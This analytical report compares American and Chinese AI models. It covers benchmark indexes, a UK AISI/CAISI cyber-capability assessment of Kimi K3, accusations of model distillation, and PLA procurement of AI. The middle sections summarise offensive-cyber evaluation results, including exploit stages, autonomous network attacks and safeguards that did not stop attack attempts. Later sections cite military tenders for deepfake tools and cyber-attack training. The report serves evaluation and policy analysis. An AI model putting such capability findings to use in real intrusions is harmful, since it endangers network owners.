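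The difference shows up with GLM-5.2. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Artificial Analysis scored it at 51, seven points above V4 Pro and only five below Opus 4.8. On most of CAISI's tests, it had hardly improved on V4 Pro. A constant gap on one index therefore does not prove CAISI wrong, but it is a good reason to doubt that the American lead was growing. In its text, CAISI claims only a lead of roughly eight months. In July it added shaded bands around its trend lines to show the range of slopes that would fit the data.

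### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI's combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, also uses item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes fitting each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Epoch AI uses a model's overall score on each benchmark, while CAISI uses results on individual tasks. Epoch AI also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, which CAISI's formula assumes is the same for every task.

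Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most of those data come from before 2026. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. The two comparisons are almost the same, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

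The four-month estimate is half of CAISI's from the same spring, but the gap in capability may have been similar. Epoch AI put it at eight index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight months to achieve. Epoch AI also calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, or eight points in about seven months.

How the lag is defined can account for the difference. Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on a given day and finds the last date when the leading American model was at that level or below, counting scores within one point as equal. American progress comes in jumps. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and no American model did clearly better until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on 18 November. If a Chinese model had scored 150 on 18 March 2026, it would have been four months behind by Epoch AI's rule, because the best American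 score was still 150 in mid-November. If the lag were counted from the release of GPT-5, the first American model to reach 150, it would have been more than seven months.

Neither definition is wrong. Epoch AI's rule measures how long ago the leader surpassed the follower's current level. Counting from GPT-5's release, as in CAISI's comparison with V4 Pro, measures how long the follower took to match the leader's earlier model. An official who didn't know this and saw the figures of four and eight months could easily think that China had caught up by four months or that one of the two organisations was incompetent.

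Both figures measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. A government preparing for the spread of a dangerous ability also needs a forecast of when Chinese models will reach today's American level. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated from Epoch AI's index that the newest Chinese model was about five months behind, but that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026, until March 2027, a lag of 11 months. The forecast lag is longer because Mythos Preview was a large jump, and less certain because it extends a trend. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 put the same Chinese model only a month and a half behind.

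Epoch AI's latest estimate covers only cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, which is at the long end of the range AISI gave for GLM-5.2. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware left out the restriction to cyber and described the result as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence".

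### How the AI Index arrived at 2.7 percent

The AI Index is a yearly report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Its 2026 edition said that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cited this finding alongside an estimate by former White House AI adviser David Sacks that the United States was six to nine months ahead.

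Stanford HAI took its figure from Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026 the best American model, Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's rating.

The division has no useful meaning, because zero on this scale is arbitrary. A chess-style rating predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone would change no prediction. But it would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent, and subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4 percent. CAISI's scale has the same property, so the 58 percent lead that the AI Index's arithmetic gives GPT-5.5 over V4 Pro has no useful meaning either.

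The 39 points can be turned into something meaningful with the usual chess formula, in which 400 points again multiply the odds by ten:

10^(39/400) ≈ 1.25, and 1.25 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 56 percent

If ties are left out, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. That lead is small, so the AI Index was right that the two models were close on this measure. But voters chose the answer they liked, often on questions that both models could handle, while CAISI measured whether a model could finish a hard task. Two models can therefore get similar votes even if only one of them can finish the hard tasks.

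Arena also has weaknesses, which the AI Index acknowledges. The Index cites research showing that companies may test several private versions of a model, and that training on conversations from the site improves results on similar tests. A high rating may partly reflect training to suit the preferences of Arena's voters.

Percentages from other indexes varied just as much. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May 2026 and, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), at 6 percent in June. By October it was around 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which also cited the AI Index's figure of 2.7 percent. China Daily is owned by the Chinese state, but it quoted both figures correctly. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable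 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 28 percent. In the meantime, Anthropic had released a stronger model and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests.

Percentages of correct answers have a true zero, but they can mislead near the top of the scale. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 Pro got about twice as many questions wrong as GPT-5.5, although their scores of 90.4 and 95.5 percent look close.

A lag in months is easier to use than any of these percentages, but officials still have to decide how long a lead they need. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. None of them had a clear answer.

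## Kimi K3 and the dispute over copied capability, 2026

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would release the model's parameters by 27 July. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57, which placed it third on the company's index behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead now seemed to be a matter of weeks, which surprised many officials and analysts.

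By late November Moonshot's best model was 18 points behind the leader on the same index, though the gap had grown mostly because the index had changed. By then, two committees of Congress had concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on copied American work. Even if every accusation is true, nobody has shown how much of K3's ability came from copying.

### Uneven launch scores

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks alongside the model. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested cyber ability, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics test among them.

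K3's results were weaker on harder science. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a score of 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, slightly above Fable 5's 92.6, but only 23.4 on the physics benchmark CritPt, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3. In Epoch AI's first mathematics tests, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

A preliminary score on Epoch AI's index put K3 between two American models from earlier in 2026. The commentator thezvi observed in *On Kimi K3* that this score was exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, and guessed that K3 was at least four months behind the American frontier and probably six. An observatory that followed the index would have had little reason to be surprised by K3.

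### The joint assessment

UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot was due to release its parameters. CAISI's report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had taken 31 days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with GLM-5.2 and with the American models that are best at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American average on ExploitBench.

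| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the two best |

ExploitBench's 41 tasks use recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running the attacker's code, the most serious outcome. K3 earned about a third of the credit but never reached the last stage.

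The network attack targets a simulated company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed it once. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

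K3's failure to achieve code execution in any of 41 tasks is solid evidence despite the small sample. Its true success rate on similar tasks is unlikely to be above 7 percent, while the leading models succeeded about half the time. Its single complete network attack in ten attempts is much less informative, because a model that succeeds 3 percent of the time and one that succeeds 30 percent of the time could both plausibly get that result.

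An average of step 17 also does not mean K3 was about half as capable as a model that finishes. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so some steps must be much harder than others. AISI says a stall may reflect weak hacking skills or an inability to sustain a long plan.

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the leading American models are unnamed. The choice of models matters a great deal. Six days earlier, CAISI had reported 38 percent on ExploitBench for Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks older than K3. K3 was therefore close to one good American model and far behind the best ones. (CAISI's earlier report also gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 percent instead of 24, so differences of a few points between the two reports mean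 little.)

### What one week left out

UK AISI normally tests a model on several simulated networks and dozens of narrow cyber tasks, such as cryptography, attacking websites and figuring out how an unfamiliar program works. The tasks span four levels of difficulty. The K3 report has results from only ExploitBench and one network, which AISI and CAISI attribute to K3's "hosting setup".

They give no details, but at launch the model was available only through Moonshot's own service. Moonshot could have seen any private questions sent through it, which may be why the testers relied heavily on ExploitBench, a public benchmark.

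They also estimated K3's overall cyber ability with item response theory, the method CAISI uses to combine many tests into one score. K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, while every other model's came from more tasks in more areas, so K3's has a wider margin of error. In a simplified calculation that treats the 41 tasks as independent and pass-or-fail, a score of 32 percent has a 95 percent range of about 18 to 46 percent. That is roughly 115 points in either direction on CAISI's scale, compared with 28 for CAISI's overall score for V4 Pro. American models had been gaining nearly 60 points a month in overall ability, so 115 points is about two months of progress.

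Partial credit should make the real range somewhat narrower. But all 41 tasks concern the same piece of software, and a model could be unusually good or bad at tasks involving it. More attempts at the same tasks would not reveal whether it is.

A fixed token budget may also have limited K3's performance. Each attempt on the simulated network ended at 100 million tokens, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 took about two and a half times as long as Fable 5 on long office tasks, partly because it wrote a lot and worked in many small steps. AISI concedes that its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it does not tune its tools to each one.

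The week's work was enough to tell officials, who had an urgent decision to make, that nobody would soon be able to download hacking ability equal to that of the best American models. But it was too narrow to support an estimate of the lag in months. AISI said it would test K3 on its usual tasks once the parameters were released. Moonshot published them on 27 July, but no result appears in public sources. The joint report, updated on 12 August, still bases its overall estimate on ExploitBench.

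Moonshot's later testing supports the finding that K3 was weak at cyber tasks. In an internal test using newly discovered flaws in widely used software, K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved 85.7 percent, according to kv.by's Russian-language news report *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 that Moonshot launched in October, solved 90.5 percent. An official who still relied on the July assessment in October would have badly underestimated Moonshot's cyber capability.

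Moonshot removed cyber material from the training of the version of K3.1 Pro meant for download, which then solved 81.0 percent of the tasks. All four percentages would fit a test of 21 tasks. If so, the model solved only two fewer after the removal. The downloadable model now differs from the one on Moonshot's service, so testers have to specify which one they used.

### The ranking from July to December

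K3 lost third place before the end of July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 entered the Artificial Analysis index in first place with 61 points, while K3 still had 57. By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth, which The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* attributes to newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

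That is only part of the explanation, because Artificial Analysis had also begun to change its tests. An update in August moved most models by less than a point. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy, and doubled the weight of private tests to 40 percent to make the index harder to game. Later that month it adopted a more difficult version of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks they carry out through a computer's command line.

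K3's own score shows the size of the effect. When K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55, 11 points more than K3 according to kv.by. The original K3 must therefore have fallen to 44, even though its parameters hadn't changed since July. It got only 13 percent on the new Terminal-Bench, which made up a tenth of the index.

| Date in 2026 | Index version | Leading model | Best Moonshot model | Gap |
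|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | 4.1 | Fable 5: 60 | K3: 57 | 3 |
| Late July | 4.1 | Opus 5: 61 | K3: 57 | 4 |
| October | 4.3 | Opus 5.5: 58 | K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 |
| 28 October | 5.0 | Opus 5.5: 58 | K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| Late November | 5.0.1 | Fable 5.2: 65 | K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

Both October rows compare the same two models. Version 5 left Opus 5.5 at 58 and cut K3.1 Pro from 55 to 46, so the new method accounts for nine of the 15 points by which the gap grew that autumn. The other six came mostly from the release of Fable 5.2.

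The new method may well be better. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* attributes the wider gap to the increase in private questions and answers, which now carry 60 percent of the weight. It says models that had gained points by preparing for public tests lost that advantage. This is plausible, but Artificial Analysis also changed the mix of subjects. It dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which K3.1 Pro was almost level with Opus 5.5, and added more science.

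Two of K3.1 Pro's weakest results also came from tests without private questions. Neither test is among the five that make up the private 60 percent in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very difficult academic questions, K3.1 Pro scored 37 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 68. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10 percent, so it accounts for about three of the 12 points between the two models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63. Contamination of older public tests may have inflated earlier Chinese scores, but K3.1 Pro also seems to have been weaker in science.

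Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time, which places models released since November 2022 on one scale. An observatory should use an index like this to track how a gap changes, and use the main index only to compare models on the same day.

Estimates of the gap in months changed less than the rankings did. In July, scaling01 estimated that K3 was about five months behind. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware also mentions a figure of nine months, which is a projection rather than a measurement.

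### The accusations of distillation

American companies had accused Moonshot of distillation, training a model on another's outputs, well before K3. In April 2026 The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had all faced such accusations, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation. After K3 launched in July, the White House claimed that Moonshot had built it by distilling Fable. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* noted that some AI experts were sceptical of the claim.

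The dates make the strongest version of the White House claim unlikely. Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when Moonshot launched K3, and Anthropic had shut off access for part of that time. DeepSeek needed almost two months for the main training of V3, a model about a quarter of K3's size. Fable's answers could have helped in the last stages of K3's training, but they can hardly have been the basis of the whole model. Moonshot could also have used older American models, which were available early enough to contribute at any stage.

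On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". *Agencies Warn Of Chinese AI Cos. Targeting US Models* (Weld, 2026) describes the accusation as one of extracting proprietary capabilities. The agencies may have evidence that outsiders lack, and their joint statement is better support for the claim than a competitor's complaint. But a finding that companies took outputs does not show how much those outputs improved their models.

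The Korea Times reports that Anthropic made a different accusation that month, that DeepSeek and Moonshot were routing some of their users' requests to Claude. If so, someone testing either company's online service might sometimes be testing an American model. There is no evidence that this affected the July cyber assessment, and K3's low scores there make it unlikely. But the possibility is another reason to prefer tests on downloaded parameters.

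On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the broadest claim, that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Their report also criticises American firms for selling training data to Chinese developers, an ordinary transaction that does not involve copying a model.

The committees investigated for seven months and received classified briefings. However, the three companies whose records they examined, Airbnb, DoorDash and the software firm Anysphere, use Chinese models and would know little about how Chinese developers trained them. The committees also drew on the September statement by the FBI, NSA and CISA, so their report is not fully independent confirmation of it. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that Anysphere had built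 its main model on one from Moonshot. American companies build on Chinese work too, though Moonshot had made this model available for others to use.

Beijing called the accusations unfounded, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Distillation is common, but that does not rebut the charge that Chinese companies used unauthorised access. Several Chinese laboratories also deny that distillation explains their progress. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that the claims were "still contested allegations".

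### What a score shows about a laboratory

A score measures what a model can do, however its developer obtained the ability, and that is usually all a network's defenders need to know. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks would have been no safer if DeepSeek had developed the whole model independently.

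Defenders also have less time than the lag in overall ability suggests. The committees' chairmen write that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cyber. They cite a September report by an American developer that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM, could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April. That five-month lag is hardly different from six, but scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview in overall ability until March 2027. A Chinese model apparently matched it in this dangerous skill half a year earlier.

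Forecasts and export controls raise a harder problem because they require an estimate of how Moonshot would fare without American models. The Soviet bomb of 1949 is a similar case. It worked whether or not spies had helped, but the amount of help mattered to anyone estimating what Soviet scientists could do on their own. To make that estimate for Moonshot, an analyst would need to see its training data or compare K3 with a version trained without American models. Outsiders can do neither, so they rely on indirect evidence.

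The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weak cyber and mathematics scores beside strong general ones could be one sign of distillation. American developers block many cyber requests, so there may be less for a rival to copy. But they do not block mathematics, and a company that had concentrated on coding and office work would show the same pattern. K3.1 Pro's rise on Moonshot's cyber test, from 33.3 to 90.5 percent with the same architecture, fits this explanation better than distillation. Moonshot attributes the rise to cyber material and exercises in its training, but nobody outside the company knows where that material came from, so copying is still possible.

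Another sign is that the leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, despite having fewer chips, as scaling01 found. Distillation could explain this, but so could training aimed at well-known tests or a follower's knowledge of which methods work. The comparison also used the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories, which would overstate how quickly Chinese laboratories improved in general. scaling01 thinks distillation contributed something but calls its extent unknown, and thezvi considers it clearly part of the explanation for K3's capability but nowhere near all of it.

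### Causes of the autumn decline

If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on the outputs of American models, they should fall behind when American companies protect those outputs better. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October, that American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning, and that DeepSeek is reportedly having difficulty as a result. The gap between American and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index grew at about the same time, so dependence looks like an obvious explanation.

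The order of events does not support the claim that stronger defences widened the gap. When K3.1 Pro came out, it was three points behind the leader under the index's method at the time, as K3 had been in July. The gap then jumped to 12 points in a day because the index changed its method. It grew by six more points mainly because Anthropic released a stronger model in November, when Moonshot had no new model of its own. The defences announced in October could have had little effect on a model that Moonshot finished that month.

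The timing of American companies' releases had also made K3 look more competitive in July than it was. scaling01 suspected at the time that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 but were holding them back. By early September both companies had new models at the top of the index.

A chip shortage is another possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Yet by October the company had found substantially more computing power to train K3.1 Pro, and it cut its prices by a third. The American rule on renting chips abroad came in November, too late to affect that model.

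Chinese models released in 2027 will be better evidence. Analysts could separate the effect of the new defences from that of the rental rule by comparing companies that rent most of their chips with companies that own theirs. If both groups fall behind by the same amount, the loss of American outputs is the more likely cause.

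## What procurement records show of Chinese military AI

A test of Kimi K3 can show what the model does, but not what China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), could do with it. An army also needs data from its own sensors, hardware that works in the field, and commanders who trust the system. The best public evidence of the PLA's progress comes from the tenders its units publish to invite bids for work and the award notices that name the winners. Researchers who have read thousands of these records say the PLA is trying AI in almost every part of its work, mostly through small projects, but they know much less about which projects succeeded.

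### How analysts find the AI contracts

CSET, the Georgetown University centre, has published much of this research. An early CSET study found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among more than 66,000 records from 2020. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, identified 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They worked as follows:

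1. They searched the notices for a long list of Chinese terms, such as "neural network", "swarm" and "target recognition".
2. They sorted the results by their titles, using longer lists of AI and non-AI terms.
3. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately judged each notice against a written definition of "AI-related".
4. If the title search and the model disagreed, a person decided.
5. The model then extracted the price, the winner and the other bidders, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

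Some of the 2,857 contracts probably involve little or no AI, because the filter is broad. Its title terms include "data", "server", "analysis" and "experiment", and its definition covers anything that "may involve" AI-enabled systems. A person reviewed only the contracts on which the title search and the model disagreed, so an ordinary database contract could stay in if both wrongly included it.

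McFaul and colleagues found 1,249 notices from May to December 2024, up from 1,039 in the same months of 2023. They give the increase as 16 percent, but it is 20 percent. They seem to have divided by the later figure instead of the earlier one. The PLA may have bought more AI or published more of its purchases.

For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul applied the same filter to tenders and found more than 9,000 from the same two years. They translated the tenders with GPT-4.1 mini and read a large subset, checking the original Chinese. Many tenders were vague or covered several uses, so the researchers did not count them by use. Their account of the PLA's priorities relies instead on their judgment of where requests were concentrated.

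Translation adds some uncertainty. The Chinese word *mubiao* can mean a weapon's target or an object that a sensor detects. A tender for "space target detection" might therefore be for attacking satellites or for routine tracking. The researchers note this ambiguity and say they included doubtful cases.

### The main suppliers

McFaul and colleagues studied the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. The table's counts of state-owned companies and their contracts are calculated from other figures in the study.

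| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The study uses the term "nontraditional vendors" for companies that report no state ownership. They make up 72 percent of these suppliers but won 26 percent of the disclosed money. The state-owned electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, while the most successful nontraditional vendor, the speech-technology company iFlytek Digital, won 20.

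The category also depends on what companies say about themselves. Sichuan Tengden, which sold a combat drone to the PLA's missile force, counts as nontraditional even though its founder came from a state aircraft design institute and two provincial-level governments invested in it.

The finding changed as others repeated it. In *Red Lines*, the CNAS report on the risks of Chinese AI, Remler (2026) wrote that nontraditional vendors were 70 percent of all organisations that won AI contracts in CSET's data. That share applies only to the 338 repeat winners, because McFaul and colleagues did not classify the other 1,222. Huxiu's Chinese translation of the report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), then gave the figure as 70 percent of winners worldwide.

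### What the PLA asked for

Many tenders were for systems to help officers make decisions. One was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and others were for tools to predict political events from news and social media. Probasco and colleagues also found many requests for help in detecting submarines and tracking satellites, two areas where the United States has an advantage.

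Some tenders were surprisingly open about sensitive work. One described a system for making deepfakes, with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another called for portable deepfake equipment for Tibet, and others for ways to search phones for signs of gambling, possibly to monitor the PLA's own personnel.

The researchers found no tender for a major weapons system. Budgets were mostly small, and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was buying prototypes. In its 2020 data, CSET had found little sign that either China or the United States was buying AI for command and control, but it warned that its methods might be the reason. The later tenders therefore don't prove that Chinese interest in such systems is new.

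Procurement records also list hardware. Costello (2026), writing for the business-intelligence firm WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records and found 374 companies involved in supplying Nvidia chips. The A100, which the United States barred from sale to China in 2022, appears in 177 records, more than any other model. WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages, so export controls had made buying the chips harder without stopping it.

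Nvidia replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than the documents show, according to Tom's Hardware. That is reasonable for training a frontier model, but running a finished one takes far fewer chips. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so nine chips could hold the model, and two ordinary eight-chip servers could run it. An army that adapts commercial models instead of training its own would probably make only small purchases.

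### From one award notice to a conclusion

In January 2024 Northwestern Polytechnical University won a contract worth about $167,000 to develop a "Multimodal Human-Machine Integrated Intelligent Decision Control System". A careless reader might conclude that AI now makes decisions for Chinese commanders. An analyst should check several things before drawing any conclusion:

- **Whether it involves AI.** "Intelligent decision control" is one of CSET's search terms, so AI is likely. "Multimodal" probably means that the system uses several kinds of input, such as speech and images. The title does not name a technique.
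- **Who the buyer and supplier are.** The buyer was probably a PLA unit, although state-owned defence companies placed some of the orders in the dataset. The university belongs to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group with close military ties, and won 33 AI contracts in two years. It hosts a national research centre for drones, so the system might control drones instead of advising a commander. But that centre does not appear in the award notices, so the connection is only a guess.
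- **What the money could buy.** The price is close to the average for a research institution. If each researcher costs $40,000 a year, an invented figure, it would pay for about four people for a year. That could produce a prototype, but not equipment for many units.
- **What happened next.** The notice records that the university won the work. It can't show that the university delivered a system, that the system passed a test or that any unit adopted it.

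An analyst can conclude that a Chinese defence buyer chose an experienced military supplier to develop a small, probably experimental system for decision-making or control. The analyst can be confident about the award and fairly confident that it involved AI, but has no evidence that the system was used. Orders from many units for the same system, a maintenance contract or an account of its use in a military exercise would be much better evidence that the PLA had put it into service.

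### What the public records leave out

The published contracts cover only a tiny part of Chinese military spending. The 2,090 award notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years. If China spends $300 billion a year on its military, that is less than 0.1 percent of its spending over those two years. Classified purchases are missing, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows how large they are.

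The gap also distorts the picture of what the PLA buys. McFaul and colleagues explain that companies that do well on a public contract may then be privately invited to do more work. A successful prototype can disappear from the public record just as the PLA starts buying it in quantity. The public notices would mostly cover small experiments whether the PLA was still experimenting or had moved on to large secret orders.

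Even the published tenders are now hard to check. The ones Probasco and colleagues used are no longer online, and the researchers left out references to individual documents because the documents were sensitive, so other analysts cannot easily test the translations or look for details that CSET missed. Chinese officials may have removed the tenders because foreigners were reading them, a reaction SCSP expected from foreign institutions, but the old notices may also have expired.

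The PLA could also publish notices to mislead. Inventing thousands of them would be difficult, because real companies would waste time bidding and analysts can check the named winners against business records. Publishing genuine notices selectively would be much easier. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was so specific to attract companies that had never worked with it. That is plausible, but officials may also have been happy for Taiwan and the United States to read about some of these projects.

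### Patents, newspapers, parades and the Pentagon

Patent filings help fill the gaps. Remler reports that Beihang University, another of the Seven Sons, filed patents that use DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms respond to small, slow aircraft flying at low altitude. The filings show what the university's researchers are working on, but a patent application doesn't require a system that works in combat.

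Military publications are better evidence of doctrine than of equipment. In February 2026 The Washington Times (2026) described an "internal Chinese military report" predicting that air warfare would inevitably become "intelligentized", the PLA's term for warfare built around AI. The "report" was an article that the army's own newspaper had published the previous September. Its author was explaining an approved idea to a wide readership, and foreign analysts could expect to see it.

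At a parade in Beijing that month, the PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets, The Decoder reported. Spectators at a parade can see that a vehicle has been built, but not how much it can do without a human operator.

The Pentagon's annual report on China has an advantage over all these sources because it can draw on secret intelligence, though readers can't check that evidence. Erickson (2026) says in *Latest Pentagon Report* that the December 2025 edition found steady progress towards the PLA's 2027 goals despite purges of military and defence-industry leaders. Overall military progress does not show that any particular AI project works.

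### Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force

The November report in which the two House committees accused Chinese developers of copying American models also presents evidence about Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models. The committees announced the report in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). An annex of less than a page covers Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the branch responsible for cyber operations.

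IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) sets out the committees' military findings. They cite three procurement records:

- In October 2024 the PLA wanted GLM models for a military office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In July 2026 it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, and asked for support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

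These notices are good evidence that the PLA wants commercial Chinese models, including for training in cyberattacks. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

They also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August. From this they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that the unit had a channel to the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed. Public readers cannot verify the visits, though the House Homeland Security Committee lists a classified annex to the same report that may contain more evidence.

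If the visits happened, it is reasonable to infer some kind of contact. It could have been a sales meeting, since the PLA had already asked for GLM on an office network, or it could have been work on hacking tools. The PLA can download Zhipu's open-weight models without a visit, so its personnel may have wanted technical help or a customised version. The public evidence does not favour any of these explanations.

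World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI* reported in December that American officials suspected hackers of using a tool called Artex to enter an unclassified network used by the CIA. The FBI had listed Zhipu's models among several that work with Artex. Anyone can download those models, so their use in an attack is not evidence that Zhipu or the PLA took part.

### From a capable model to a working military system

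Remler judges Chinese models good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning, but too immature for wider military use. Part of the evidence is their performance on software tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, the leading Chinese models solved about 50 percent of the problems, while GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved more than 55 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 56.2 percent, slightly above GPT-5.2 and well below Opus 4.6.

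These tests are weak evidence of military usefulness because neither requires a model to recognise a ship in a poor satellite image or weigh contradictory reports about a target. Remler's better evidence comes from the United States, whose forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to help choose targets in Iran in 2026 and struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. But the American military had already built systems to combine its targeting data. A Chinese unit with an equally good model could do much less if its data were scattered across old systems.

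Remler lists other obstacles. Large models need too much power to run on most weapons, and a missile moves too fast to wait for an answer from a distant server. Jamming and damaged sensors make current AI less reliable, and commanders have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Remler thinks the PLA could overcome these engineering and bureaucratic problems, partly by using smaller versions of the best models.

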